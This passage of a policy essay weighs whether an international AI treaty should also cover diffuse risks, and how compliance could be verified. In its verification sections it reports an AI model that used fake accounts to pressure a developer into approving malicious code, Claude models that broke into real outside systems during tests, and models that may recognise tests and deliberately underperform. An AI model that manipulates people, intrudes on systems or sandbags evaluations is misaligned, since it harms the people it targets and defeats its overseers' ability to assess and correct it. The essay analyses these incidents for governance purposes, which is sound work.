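Most of the risk of correlated failures is easy to specify. A treaty could require operators of essential services to record which model and which cloud each critical function relies on, to practise running without them, and to report serious failures within a day. Writing such a rule does not require a theory of human influence. Herding is the exception, because a regulator would have to limit how similar two models may be, and researchers have not agreed on a limit.

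Governments also agree that correlated failures are harmful. Barnett can argue that people might live well after losing most of their influence, but nobody defends a simultaneous failure of the payment system. The disagreement is about the drawbacks of preventing one. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, broadly accepted the Financial Stability Board's account of the risks but asked that its practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules. Firms also have good reasons to use the same few suppliers, which can often afford better security than a small bank could. A treaty that forced firms to spread their business across more suppliers to prevent one large failure could cause more small ones.

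Outages can have strong effects across borders, as an error in one American company's update showed. Banks also owe each other money, so a failure in one country can stop payments in another. Unlike in the competitive case from the previous section, however, a country that makes its hospitals keep a backup gets most of the benefit itself. But it cannot easily inspect a foreign supplier on its own, or learn that the same model has already failed somewhere else.

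Inspectors could check registers, contracts and the results of practice runs much more easily than whether officials still exercise real judgement, but foreign governments may be reluctant to let them.

Whether the duties would reduce the risk depends on the kind of failure. Practice runs and backups should shorten outages, provided the backups don't depend on the same cloud or network as the original. The studies of different models suggest that a second model is a weak safeguard against shared errors, so an operator would need an independent check, such as having people decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed requiring that humans, rather than the AI, carry out the actions it recommends in power and water systems, which would give operators a chance to catch such errors. Nobody can yet say which duty would work against herding.

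Correlated failure therefore passes most of the tests that gradual disempowerment fails, especially agreement about the harm and evidence that a duty would help. This conclusion is clear for outages, more doubtful for shared errors and weak for herding.

### Whether supervisors need a treaty

A sceptic could accept all of this and conclude that it is a job for technical supervisors. The Basel capital standards, which set how much of their own funds banks should hold against losses, are a good precedent. They are not legally binding, yet more than 100 countries have adopted versions of them. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the Board's voluntary AI practices to influence supervisors in a similar way. Experts can also revise a standard in a year or two, whereas the Council of Europe's convention is still not in force. The Future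 Society recorded that even participants at the Athens Roundtable, many of whom wanted red lines, broadly agreed that using sector rules, procurement and existing laws was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty.

The sceptic is largely right about finance, where a general AI treaty would add little and might reopen questions that supervisors have settled. Supervisors already know each other and can write binding rules at home, and DORA shows that a jurisdiction with a large market can impose duties on foreign suppliers without their governments' consent.

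The argument is weaker elsewhere. A health ministry in a small country has no network of fellow supervisors like the Financial Stability Board, and a cloud company could leave that country's market with little loss of revenue. Voluntary standards have worked in banking partly because lenders and investors distrust banks that ignore them, but hospitals face no such pressure. A small state that copied DORA might also face American pressure to drop the rule. A shared international duty would make the rule easier to defend, just as the tobacco convention helped Uruguay defend its tobacco rules.

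A treaty for this purpose could be very narrow. In 1986 the Soviet Union left its neighbours to discover the fallout from Chernobyl themselves. Within five months states had negotiated a convention requiring each party to notify countries that a nuclear accident might affect. An equivalent for AI would require governments to pass on reports of serious failures in widely used models. It would do little for outages, which customers notice within minutes, but it would help more with shared errors. For example, a regulator in one country might find that a model misreads a certain kind of scan while hospitals in thirty other countries still rely on it.

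Even a successful treaty of this kind would do little about gradual disempowerment. Ten banks could buy ten truly different models, remove most of the risk of failing together, and still dismiss every loan officer they employ. Of the treaty's duties, the practice run would do the most to reduce both risks, because a bank can keep lending for a week without its model only if it still employs people who know how to judge a loan.

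## Whether compliance could be verified

A rule that hospitals must practise running without their AI models reassures other countries only if they can find out whether hospitals do so. To verify compliance, countries need an act they can observe, access to the place where it would happen, and a way to tell a breach from an accident or from conduct the treaty allows. A limit of 100 missile silos meets all three conditions because a silo is a large concrete shaft, satellites can photograph it without anyone's permission, and no army builds one by accident.

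Compliance with a duty to "preserve human influence" would be very hard to verify. No single decision to hand work to software would break it, so inspectors would have no particular act to look for. They would also have too many places to inspect. Chemical weapons inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites a year, out of roughly 5,000 that governments have declared. Germany alone has more than 10,000 municipalities, and inspectors would also have to consider its companies, courts and broadcasters.

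Even with perfect access, an inspector could not say who was at fault. Suppose officials decide 80 of every 100 benefit claims and software decides the rest. If a recession raises the number of claims by 60% and the software takes all the extra ones, the officials' share falls to 50%, although they decide as many claims as before. One government could call this a breach and the other an emergency measure, and the terms of the duty would not determine which was right.

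### What an inspector learns from a signature

Negotiators could choose a narrower duty, such as a rule that a named official must approve every decision to stop someone's benefits. The agency's records would then contain a name, a time and the word "approved", whether the official had studied the file or clicked without opening it.

The time spent on each case sometimes reveals carelessness. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal company records, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A minimum time per case would prevent reviews this short, but officials could meet it by leaving the file open on the screen.

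Counting how often officials overrule the software is not much better. Suppose an inspector finds that they correctly overruled it in 9 of 10,000 cases. They caught nearly all of its mistakes if it made 10, but missed 91 if it made 100. The inspector cannot tell which without deciding the cases again to find the true number of mistakes.

Planting faulty recommendations among the real ones, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem because the tester knows which ones are wrong. But a government that tests itself can plant errors that are easy to spot, or warn staff when the test will happen. A foreign inspector would have to insert false recommendations into another country's benefits system, which hardly any government would allow. An independent national audit office could run the test well, and friendly countries might trust its results, but rivals probably would not.

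### Chips, training runs and what a model can do

People who want to limit a treaty to acute risks often assume that those risks are the verifiable ones, and they are largely right about the training of the most capable models. Training these models takes enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and large collections of chips are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could locate such chips, confirm that a known group of them is not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that a developer's test results are authentic.

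The arithmetic helps the inspector. Suppose a treaty requires approval for any run of more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and each chip can do $10^{15}$ a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. With 20,000 chips, a developer would reach the limit after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 145 days. With 1,000 chips it would take almost eight years. An inspector who knew how many chips a site held could therefore rule out a forbidden run at a small site without seeing any of the developer's code.

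A determined state would try to evade verification, for instance by splitting a training run across several sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out options for detecting hidden backdoors in chips, accounting for calculations that a developer repeats, and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. Many of the technologies it describes had not yet been built or tested against a serious attempt to cheat.

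The larger difficulty is that the number of calculations used in training is only a proxy for risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges this about its own limit, which it uses because the field does not understand AI safety well enough to discuss verifying safety directly. The proxy also weakens as training methods improve. If the calculations needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that required $10^{26}$ today would require $10^{25}$ in a little over three years, well below the limit. According to The Future Society, participants at the Athens Roundtable raised the same concern and wanted limits that adapt as methods improve.

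Checking a model's abilities directly is harder than counting chips. A model that fails a hundred questions about making a pathogen more infectious may lack the knowledge, but it may also be refusing to answer, need a better prompt, or have recognised the test and answered badly on purpose. A correct answer proves that the ability exists, but a treaty on acute risks would mostly need proof that it is absent, which a failed test doesn't provide.

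IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international meetings of AI scientists, deals with this by requiring developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* takes the same approach, but says that developers of current language models "probably" could not meet the standard. One of the IDAIS red lines forbids AI systems to "unduly increase" their power and influence. It would be as hard for an inspector to verify compliance with that as with a duty to preserve human influence.

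A model's intentions are the hardest thing to check. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model from the American company Anthropic used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and the company disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models noticed the test. Inspectors from rival states are unlikely to settle that question if two expert teams on good terms cannot.

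Telling a breach from an accident is also difficult for acute risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the mistake explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from the letter. If a treaty had banned autonomous cyberattacks, some people would have called these incidents breaches and others would have called them accidents.

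### How much METR could rule out

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has had more access to a leading developer than most outsiders get. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

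The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it may understate what a full inspection could establish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists some of the same weaknesses, including that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

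METR's access then improved greatly. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), a Japanese editor, reported that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that METR and Anthropic both remained very uncertain about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

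Anthropic redacted from the public version of its report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its acceleration study, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while acknowledging in the private version that the speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. If a treaty had required a pause at two, compliance would have depended on a difference of 0.03 in an estimate that outsiders could not see.

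Anthropic invited these reviewers. A government that let in inspectors from a rival state would have stronger reasons to withhold the same material, and the inspectors would have less reason to trust what they received.

Even simple facts can go unnoticed without access. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and an inspector could check whether they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Outsiders could read about it in the August risk report. A right to inspect would help a great deal in verifying facts of this kind, but much less in determining a model's goals or capabilities.

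### Chemical and biological weapons

States have already tried both verified and unverified bans on acute risks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and an organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check them. In 2023 it confirmed that members had destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. The system works best on what governments declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large arsenal, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

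The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not prove otherwise for more than a decade, until President Yeltsin admitted the truth. Without access to the laboratory, outsiders could not establish that the release was an accident or that the work there breached the convention.

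Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets and still fail to catch a determined cheat. They had a point about the science, because a military quantity of nerve agent requires a large stock of unusual chemicals, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample with the same equipment that makes vaccines. The convention bans biological agents held without a peaceful justification, so an inspector would often have to judge a laboratory's purpose.

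Large training runs resemble the chemical weapons case because they need bulky equipment that few factories can supply. A model's dangerous abilities are closer to the biological weapons case, where compliance is harder to verify. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention anyway, so weak verification alone is no reason to reject duties on diffuse risks. But the convention's history gives little reassurance that such an agreement would restrain a powerful member that wanted to cheat.

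### What tankers taught negotiators about proxies

The most useful precedent for diffuse risks is oil pollution from tankers. Until the 1950s, tankers that had delivered their cargo filled some empty tanks with seawater for stability and washed out others. The water mixed with the oil left on the tank walls, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before the next port. An average tanker discharged about 400 tonnes of oil per voyage this way, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, and over a year the practice put about twice as much oil into the sea as accidents did. The damage, like that from a diffuse AI risk, came from many routine decisions to save money.

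Governments tried two kinds of rule, one of which limited how much oil tankers could discharge. On any voyage without cargo, a captain could release no more than 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. For a tanker carrying 100,000 tonnes, that was about 6.7 tonnes instead of 400. If every captain had obeyed, the limit would have almost ended the pollution. But violations happened far out at sea, where few people could see them. Inspectors in an oil-exporting port could infer a violation if a tanker arrived with suspiciously clean tanks, though exporting states had little reason to annoy their customers.

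The other rule required equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 needed separate tanks for ballast water, so that seawater never touched the oily ones, and a system for washing tanks with crude oil instead of water. Older ships needed one or the other, depending on their age. Shipping states objected strongly because separate tanks cost $5 million a ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling under the discharge limit could save $17,000 worth of oil.

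Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* reports that the equipment rule for tankers, though more expensive, achieved "dramatically higher levels of compliance" than the discharge limit. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and owners had strong economic reasons to break either. By 1991, 94% of tankers built before 1980 had the required equipment, as did 98% of newer ones. The figures for discharges are rougher because the breaches happened out of sight. In oil company surveys from the 1970s, as the limit was coming into force, the companies' own tankers released about three times the permitted amount on average. Independent owners, who ran most of the fleet, did far worse.

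High compliance sometimes means only that a treaty required little, but this tanker rule cost $5 million a ship. Compliance was high partly because an owner could not break the rule alone. Breaking it required a shipyard to build the tanker without the required tanks, a certifying body to approve it and an insurer to cover it, and none of them gained anything by helping. Any port could then check the ship and detain it, which cost the owner far more than a typical fine.

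The tanks also worked largely regardless of the crew's intentions, because the pipes kept seawater away from the oil. The oil-washing system was less reliable, since the crew had to use it properly. A human signature on an AI decision is a weaker safeguard still, because its value depends entirely on the effort of the person signing. A ministry can also change its software the day after an inspection, whereas a tanker's crew cannot remove its tanks between ports.

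### Possible equivalents for AI

A register of AI use in government is the most obvious proxy obligation. Each state would publish which systems its agencies use and for what, and other states could read the list without sending inspectors. Governments that have tried to keep such registers domestically have struggled. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories. The UK made a similar register compulsory for central departments in early 2024, but *The Guardian* reported that November that no department had registered a system since.

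Even a complete register would reflect the harm only loosely, because software that sorts letters and software that in effect decides who gets a visa would each take up one line. Agencies could also comply on paper by describing the visa software as advisory, since an official signs the result. New York City's law on automated hiring tools has a similar problem, as it requires employers to publish a bias audit only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces their own judgement. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found 18 published audits. They could not say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers decide whether their tools fall under it.

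Incident reports suit correlated failure much better than gradual disempowerment, because they record the harm itself. For gradual disempowerment they could mislead, since people hand over more decisions when the software works well, and a country with no incidents might be losing influence fastest. A state can also keep its numbers low by defining "serious" narrowly or by not looking. Even honest reporters can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three break-ins. It discovered a fourth only while assembling files for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. A treaty should therefore judge states partly on how they search, because rewarding low counts alone could reward carelessness.

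Disclosure by providers comes closest to the tanker rule's use of shipyards and insurers. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so they could report which ministries, hospitals and banks rely on them. EU financial supervisors already gather this kind of information from banks. Inspectors could also check the registers against these reports. If a ministry listed 40 systems and its suppliers' invoices covered 65, an inspector could ask about the difference. At the Athens Roundtable, participants suggested that companies renting out computing power should log large AI workloads, which would help in a similar way.

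Disclosure shows how much institutions depend on an AI provider, and that dependence is close to the cause of correlated failure. It reveals less about human influence, since an institution can use AI heavily without losing control. Companies could comply formally but reveal little, either by reporting totals too broad to show which institutions depend on them or by claiming commercial secrecy, as Anthropic did over METR's evidence. Providers also cannot report how a ministry uses a model that it downloaded and runs on its own machines.

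The practice run without AI, which would help with both risks, is the closest equivalent to separate ballast tanks. A foreign observer could spend two days in a benefits office with the system off and count how many claims the staff decided. The observer would not need to judge how attentive staff were or read code. Governments could still stage the run by announcing it months ahead, borrowing experienced staff from elsewhere or choosing a quiet week. Short notice and a random choice of office would make that harder. A successful run would show that people could take the decisions back, but not who makes them on an ordinary day.

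## Whether adding diffuse risks would endanger agreement on acute ones

A foreign observer may be able to check a practice run in a benefits office, but that doesn't mean the duty to hold one belongs in the same treaty as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. Someone who wants a narrow treaty can accept that some duties on diffuse risks are clear, useful and verifiable, and still think that negotiating over them would cost too much. The argument has three premises:

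1. Governments have few diplomats and little political attention to spare, so work on diffuse risks takes time from acute ones.
2. Each added subject gives more governments a reason to refuse the whole agreement.
3. Weak clauses on diffuse risks would lower the standard of the rest.

A government that accepted all three would want a treaty on acute risks only, however serious it thought the diffuse ones were.

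### Diplomats and political attention

Negotiating capacity is scarce. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, reports that India's foreign service had 4,888 staff worldwide at the end of 2023, compared with about 8,000 for China and 30,000 for the United States. Most countries have far fewer than India. A delegation of two cannot follow three simultaneous sessions on pathogens, bank software and welfare offices. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which is broadly favourable to the tobacco convention, warns that treaty negotiations are expensive, bring benefits only years later and can end in an ineffective text.

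But diplomats and experts specialise. A labour ministry official who drafts rules on staffing benefits offices would not otherwise be drafting rules on pathogens. Presidents and prime ministers are harder to replace, because they settle the points that officials cannot, and they have time for only a few.

Leicht uses the EU's AI Act to show how political leaders can disrupt a negotiation when they get involved late. The act began as a technical law on consumer products. Once AI became a prominent political issue, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials, reopened compromises they had not made themselves, and nearly let the act fail. Leicht expects the same in any long negotiation over AI, and prefers small agreements that governments reach quickly in response to a crisis. The model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one risk from one country and had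 the support of China and Russia. That deal did not last, since the United States left it in 2018.

This is a good reason to keep a negotiation short, but a weaker reason to choose acute risks as its subject, because a narrow agenda is efficient only if leaders still care about that subject at the end. Leicht points out that if governments send security officials to the talks and unemployment then becomes the urgent issue, the governments will have to start again.

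### From Bletchley to Delhi

The international AI summits look like a case of crowding out. The British government hosted the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and focused on the dangers of the most capable models. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts gave much of the programme to jobs, culture, investment and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries endorsed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Delhi summit in February 2026 emphasised development and wider access to AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives.

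The list of supporters grew as safety lost its central place, but this does not show that the new subjects pushed safety out. In Leicht's account, the British lost control of the summit series as more governments took an interest in AI without sharing Britain's focus on safety, and the French eventually dropped that focus. If so, safety lost its place and the agenda broadened because many participants had other priorities.

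American politics also changed. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A summit solely on engineered pathogens would have faced the same administration.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is better evidence for crowding out. British officials complained that the text did too little to address national security and lacked practical detail on global governance, so a broad text did lose the support of a government that cared about acute risks. But the French hosts largely replaced one subject with another. Nobody at Paris tried to add jobs to a firm agreement on catastrophic risks, because the Bletchley declaration was not binding and no firm agreement existed. The International AI Safety Report, one of the declaration's main products, appeared before the two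 later summits and covers both biological weapons and the labour market.

### When an extra subject helps

If every government has to consent, extra clauses can be costly. Suppose 20 governments are negotiating and each has a 98% chance of accepting a ban on AI models that help to build biological weapons. The chance that all 20 accept is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. Now suppose the draft also includes a duty on diffuse risks that each government has a 95% chance of accepting, and that a government that dislikes either clause rejects the whole text. The chance of agreement falls to

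$$0.98^{20} \times 0.95^{20} \approx 24\%$$

Governments often accept a clause they dislike in return for one they want, but this calculation assumes they never do. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding an issue can make a previously impossible agreement possible, though it can also rule out one that was within reach.

A hypothetical example shows both effects. State A is home to leading AI companies and fears a biological attack. State B buys its AI from abroad, thinks such an attack is unlikely, and worries more about its hospitals' dependence on foreign models. The numbers represent what each government expects to gain or lose.

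| Clause | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on models that help build biological weapons | +4 | −1 |
| Duty to warn foreign customers of serious model faults | −1 | +3 |
| Both clauses together | +3 | +2 |
| Both clauses plus a limit on automating industry | −2 | +3 |

B would refuse the ban on its own because the burden of enforcing it exceeds the benefit B expects. A would refuse the duty to warn on its own. Both would sign a treaty that combined the two, so including the diffuse risk makes agreement on the acute one possible. The limit on industrial automation would leave A worse off by 5 and B better off by only 1, so adding it prevents agreement.

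The political scientist Heather Elko McKibben argues that linking issues works best when gains and losses offset each other. Each side then has more reason to be honest about what it wants and to bargain cooperatively.

Some historical evidence suggests that linking issues helps negotiators reach agreement. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945 and found that offering economic terms raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. But those governments were looking for allies, and rivals who want to restrain each other may find it harder to trade concessions.

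The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a closer precedent. It concerns one kind of weapon, and *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that it has probably restrained states. But the treaty was also a trade in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. This gave governments that cared more about electricity than about proliferation a reason to join.

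Large packages can also fail. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, governments agreed to a package that covered subjects from farming to patents and had to be accepted almost whole. They tried a similar approach in the Doha Round, which began in 2001. Kahler cites that round's failure as an example of the deadlock that consensus produces in large forums.

Someone who favours a narrow treaty could reply that A can win B's signature by offering money, chips or cheaper access to models instead of adding a diffuse risk to the treaty. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, set up a fund to help poorer countries replace the banned chemicals. Such offers are sensible when B just wants compensation, but less suitable when B wants to know whether the model in its hospitals is failing elsewhere, since only a supplier or its government can provide that information. The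 case for linkage is therefore quite strong for warnings about correlated failures, but weak for a general promise to preserve human influence, because most of the benefits of that promise would stay within the country that kept it.

### The words the red-lines campaign avoided

The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not mention extinction. When a reader of an online forum regretted this, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, replied that the omission was deliberate, because a message centred on extinction would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. The team wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, after early trials with signatories and advice that policymakers would find this more concrete.

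The organisers also left specific red lines out of the main text. Segerie says that including one would probably have doomed the project, and that even the core team was unsure about the wording.

These choices support the premise that each added item can drive away supporters. But the items that worried the organisers belonged to the acute part of the agenda. A narrow treaty would contain specific prohibitions, and extinction is the most extreme outcome it would aim to prevent. Mass unemployment, a diffuse risk, stayed in the text. "Losing meaningful human control" is also broad enough to cover both a system that escapes its operators and a country that gradually hands its ministries over to AI.

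An open letter is a poor model of a treaty because a signatory who dislikes one sentence can ignore it afterwards without consequence. Segerie wrote in another comment that many more people agree about the risks of AI than about what to do. For that reason, a long list of dangers may attract signatures even though a long list of duties probably would not.

### Whether weak clauses spread

The fear that vague clauses would weaken a treaty has a real basis. In the early 1990s, several scholars found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

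"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger punishments. In the paper's example, two states would each charge a tariff of 100% without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each state answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because beyond that point a state gains more from cheating than it later loses.

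Consensus can produce very shallow agreements. According to Downs and colleagues, governments around the Mediterranean agreed on a plan against pollution only by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping. Pollution then increased. A treaty clause on gradual disempowerment could easily be just as shallow, with governments promising to "promote appropriate human oversight" and changing nothing.

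It is less clear why that clause would weaken a ban on biological weapons in the same document. Downs and colleagues suggest that agreements with many members may tend to be shallow, but they are discussing the number of countries rather than the number of subjects, and they write that they do not know whether states must choose between depth and wide membership. A weak clause might do harm if leaders took credit for signing it and lost interest in the harder duties. It might also do harm if one penalty applied to every breach, because governments that could not predict what the vague clause would require might insist on a mild penalty. Drafters could avoid this second problem by attaching penalties only to the specific duties.

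Adding subjects to a treaty can make its ban easier to enforce. Suppose a state would gain 3 by secretly breaking the ban on biological weapons and lose 2 when the others responded by abandoning it, leaving the state better off for cheating. If the same treaty also gave the state warnings of model faults worth 2, and the others could suspend those too, it would lose 4 and do better to comply. Downs and colleagues count such links between subjects among the ways states can enforce agreements. The threat to suspend warnings has to be credible, though, and many governments would hesitate to withhold a warning that might protect another country's patients.

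Narrow treaties can also be shallow. SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet agreement, dealt only with strategic nuclear weapons, and according to Downs and colleagues, it allowed the total number of warheads to grow by 50–70%. They are also sceptical of the Montreal Protocol, citing research suggesting that its early limits mostly required cuts that polluters were already willing to make. This weakens the protocol as a precedent for regulating a diffuse harm against strong economic resistance, although governments tightened the limits considerably from 1990 onwards.

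### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

A narrow subject is not enough to secure agreement. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, for well over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Formal negotiations had still not begun when Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed them before the convention's review conference in November 2026.

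The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement did not commit governments to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. On Monday, Russia held up the agenda. A clear majority then supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, objections had put all the operative parts of that proposal in doubt. On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term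 that hardly anyone seemed to understand.

During the night, the majority gave up the presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Ninety minutes later, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

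A narrow subject did not help at the conference, where powerful states wanted to keep a weapon and each had a veto. Advocates of a narrow treaty might say that broader talks would have gone even worse, and the conference's outcome does not rule that out. The same convention did produce a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, when few armies depended on them. Campaigners against landmines got a treaty two years later by leaving the consensus forum, and most countries joined it, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

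These cases suggest that the number of subjects matters less to agreement than what the strongest states would have to give up and who can block the text. A duty to warn hospitals about faulty models covers a wide range of institutions but does not threaten any country's military. The United States and Russia might therefore accept it more readily than limits on a single class of weapon.

### What a review of 53 treaties found

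In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest statistical study so far of whether treaties achieve their aims, a meta-analysis that combined the results of earlier studies, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated treaties' effects, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

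Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The team found no significant overall effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some results were worse; the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour, as Poirier and Hoffman note in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

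Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because each additional government weakened the text a little.

The study does not directly test the case against adding subjects, because it compared the size of the forum, not the number of subjects covered. Trade agreements, which often cover many subjects, did best. The transparency result is more troubling for duties on diffuse risks, since registers of AI use and incident reports are mainly transparency measures. It would be equally troubling for an acute-risk treaty that relied on companies disclosing their safety tests.

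The evidence has serious limits. Countries have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, the team converted results to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore score as highly as a large effect in a small one. Finding no effect is also weak evidence that there was none, especially for security treaties. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that few countries have built nuclear weapons and they kept their programmes secret, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the result.

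Countries also choose which treaties to join, and those that sign may already intend to comply, which would make a treaty look more effective than it is. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract such countries and still change what they do. The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness, because governments may accept sanctions only on matters they already take seriously. Hoffman concludes that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That is a reasonable warning to negotiators, but this evidence is too weak to support it as a general rule.

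### Two forums instead of one

Governments could avoid much of the dispute by negotiating over the two kinds of risk separately. A small group of states with advanced chips and leading AI companies could deal with biological weapons and systems that escape control. Health ministries, labour ministries and regulators could meet elsewhere to discuss dependence on AI.

For those most worried about acute risks, the main gain from a narrow agreement would be speed. The finding on forum size gives some support for negotiating in a small group. Kahler thinks the major powers may still cooperate in narrow areas where they fear the same outcome, including AI, though probably through informal arrangements. President Trump has shown some interest in such an agreement. His administration rejected centralised global governance of AI, but he told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that it would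 pioneer an AI verification system to enforce the ban on biological weapons, as Segerie noted.

However, the small group could not use the same agreement to offer an outside country warnings about hospital software in return for restricting dangerous models on that country's territory. Outside countries might also see the group as a club of rich states protecting their lead.

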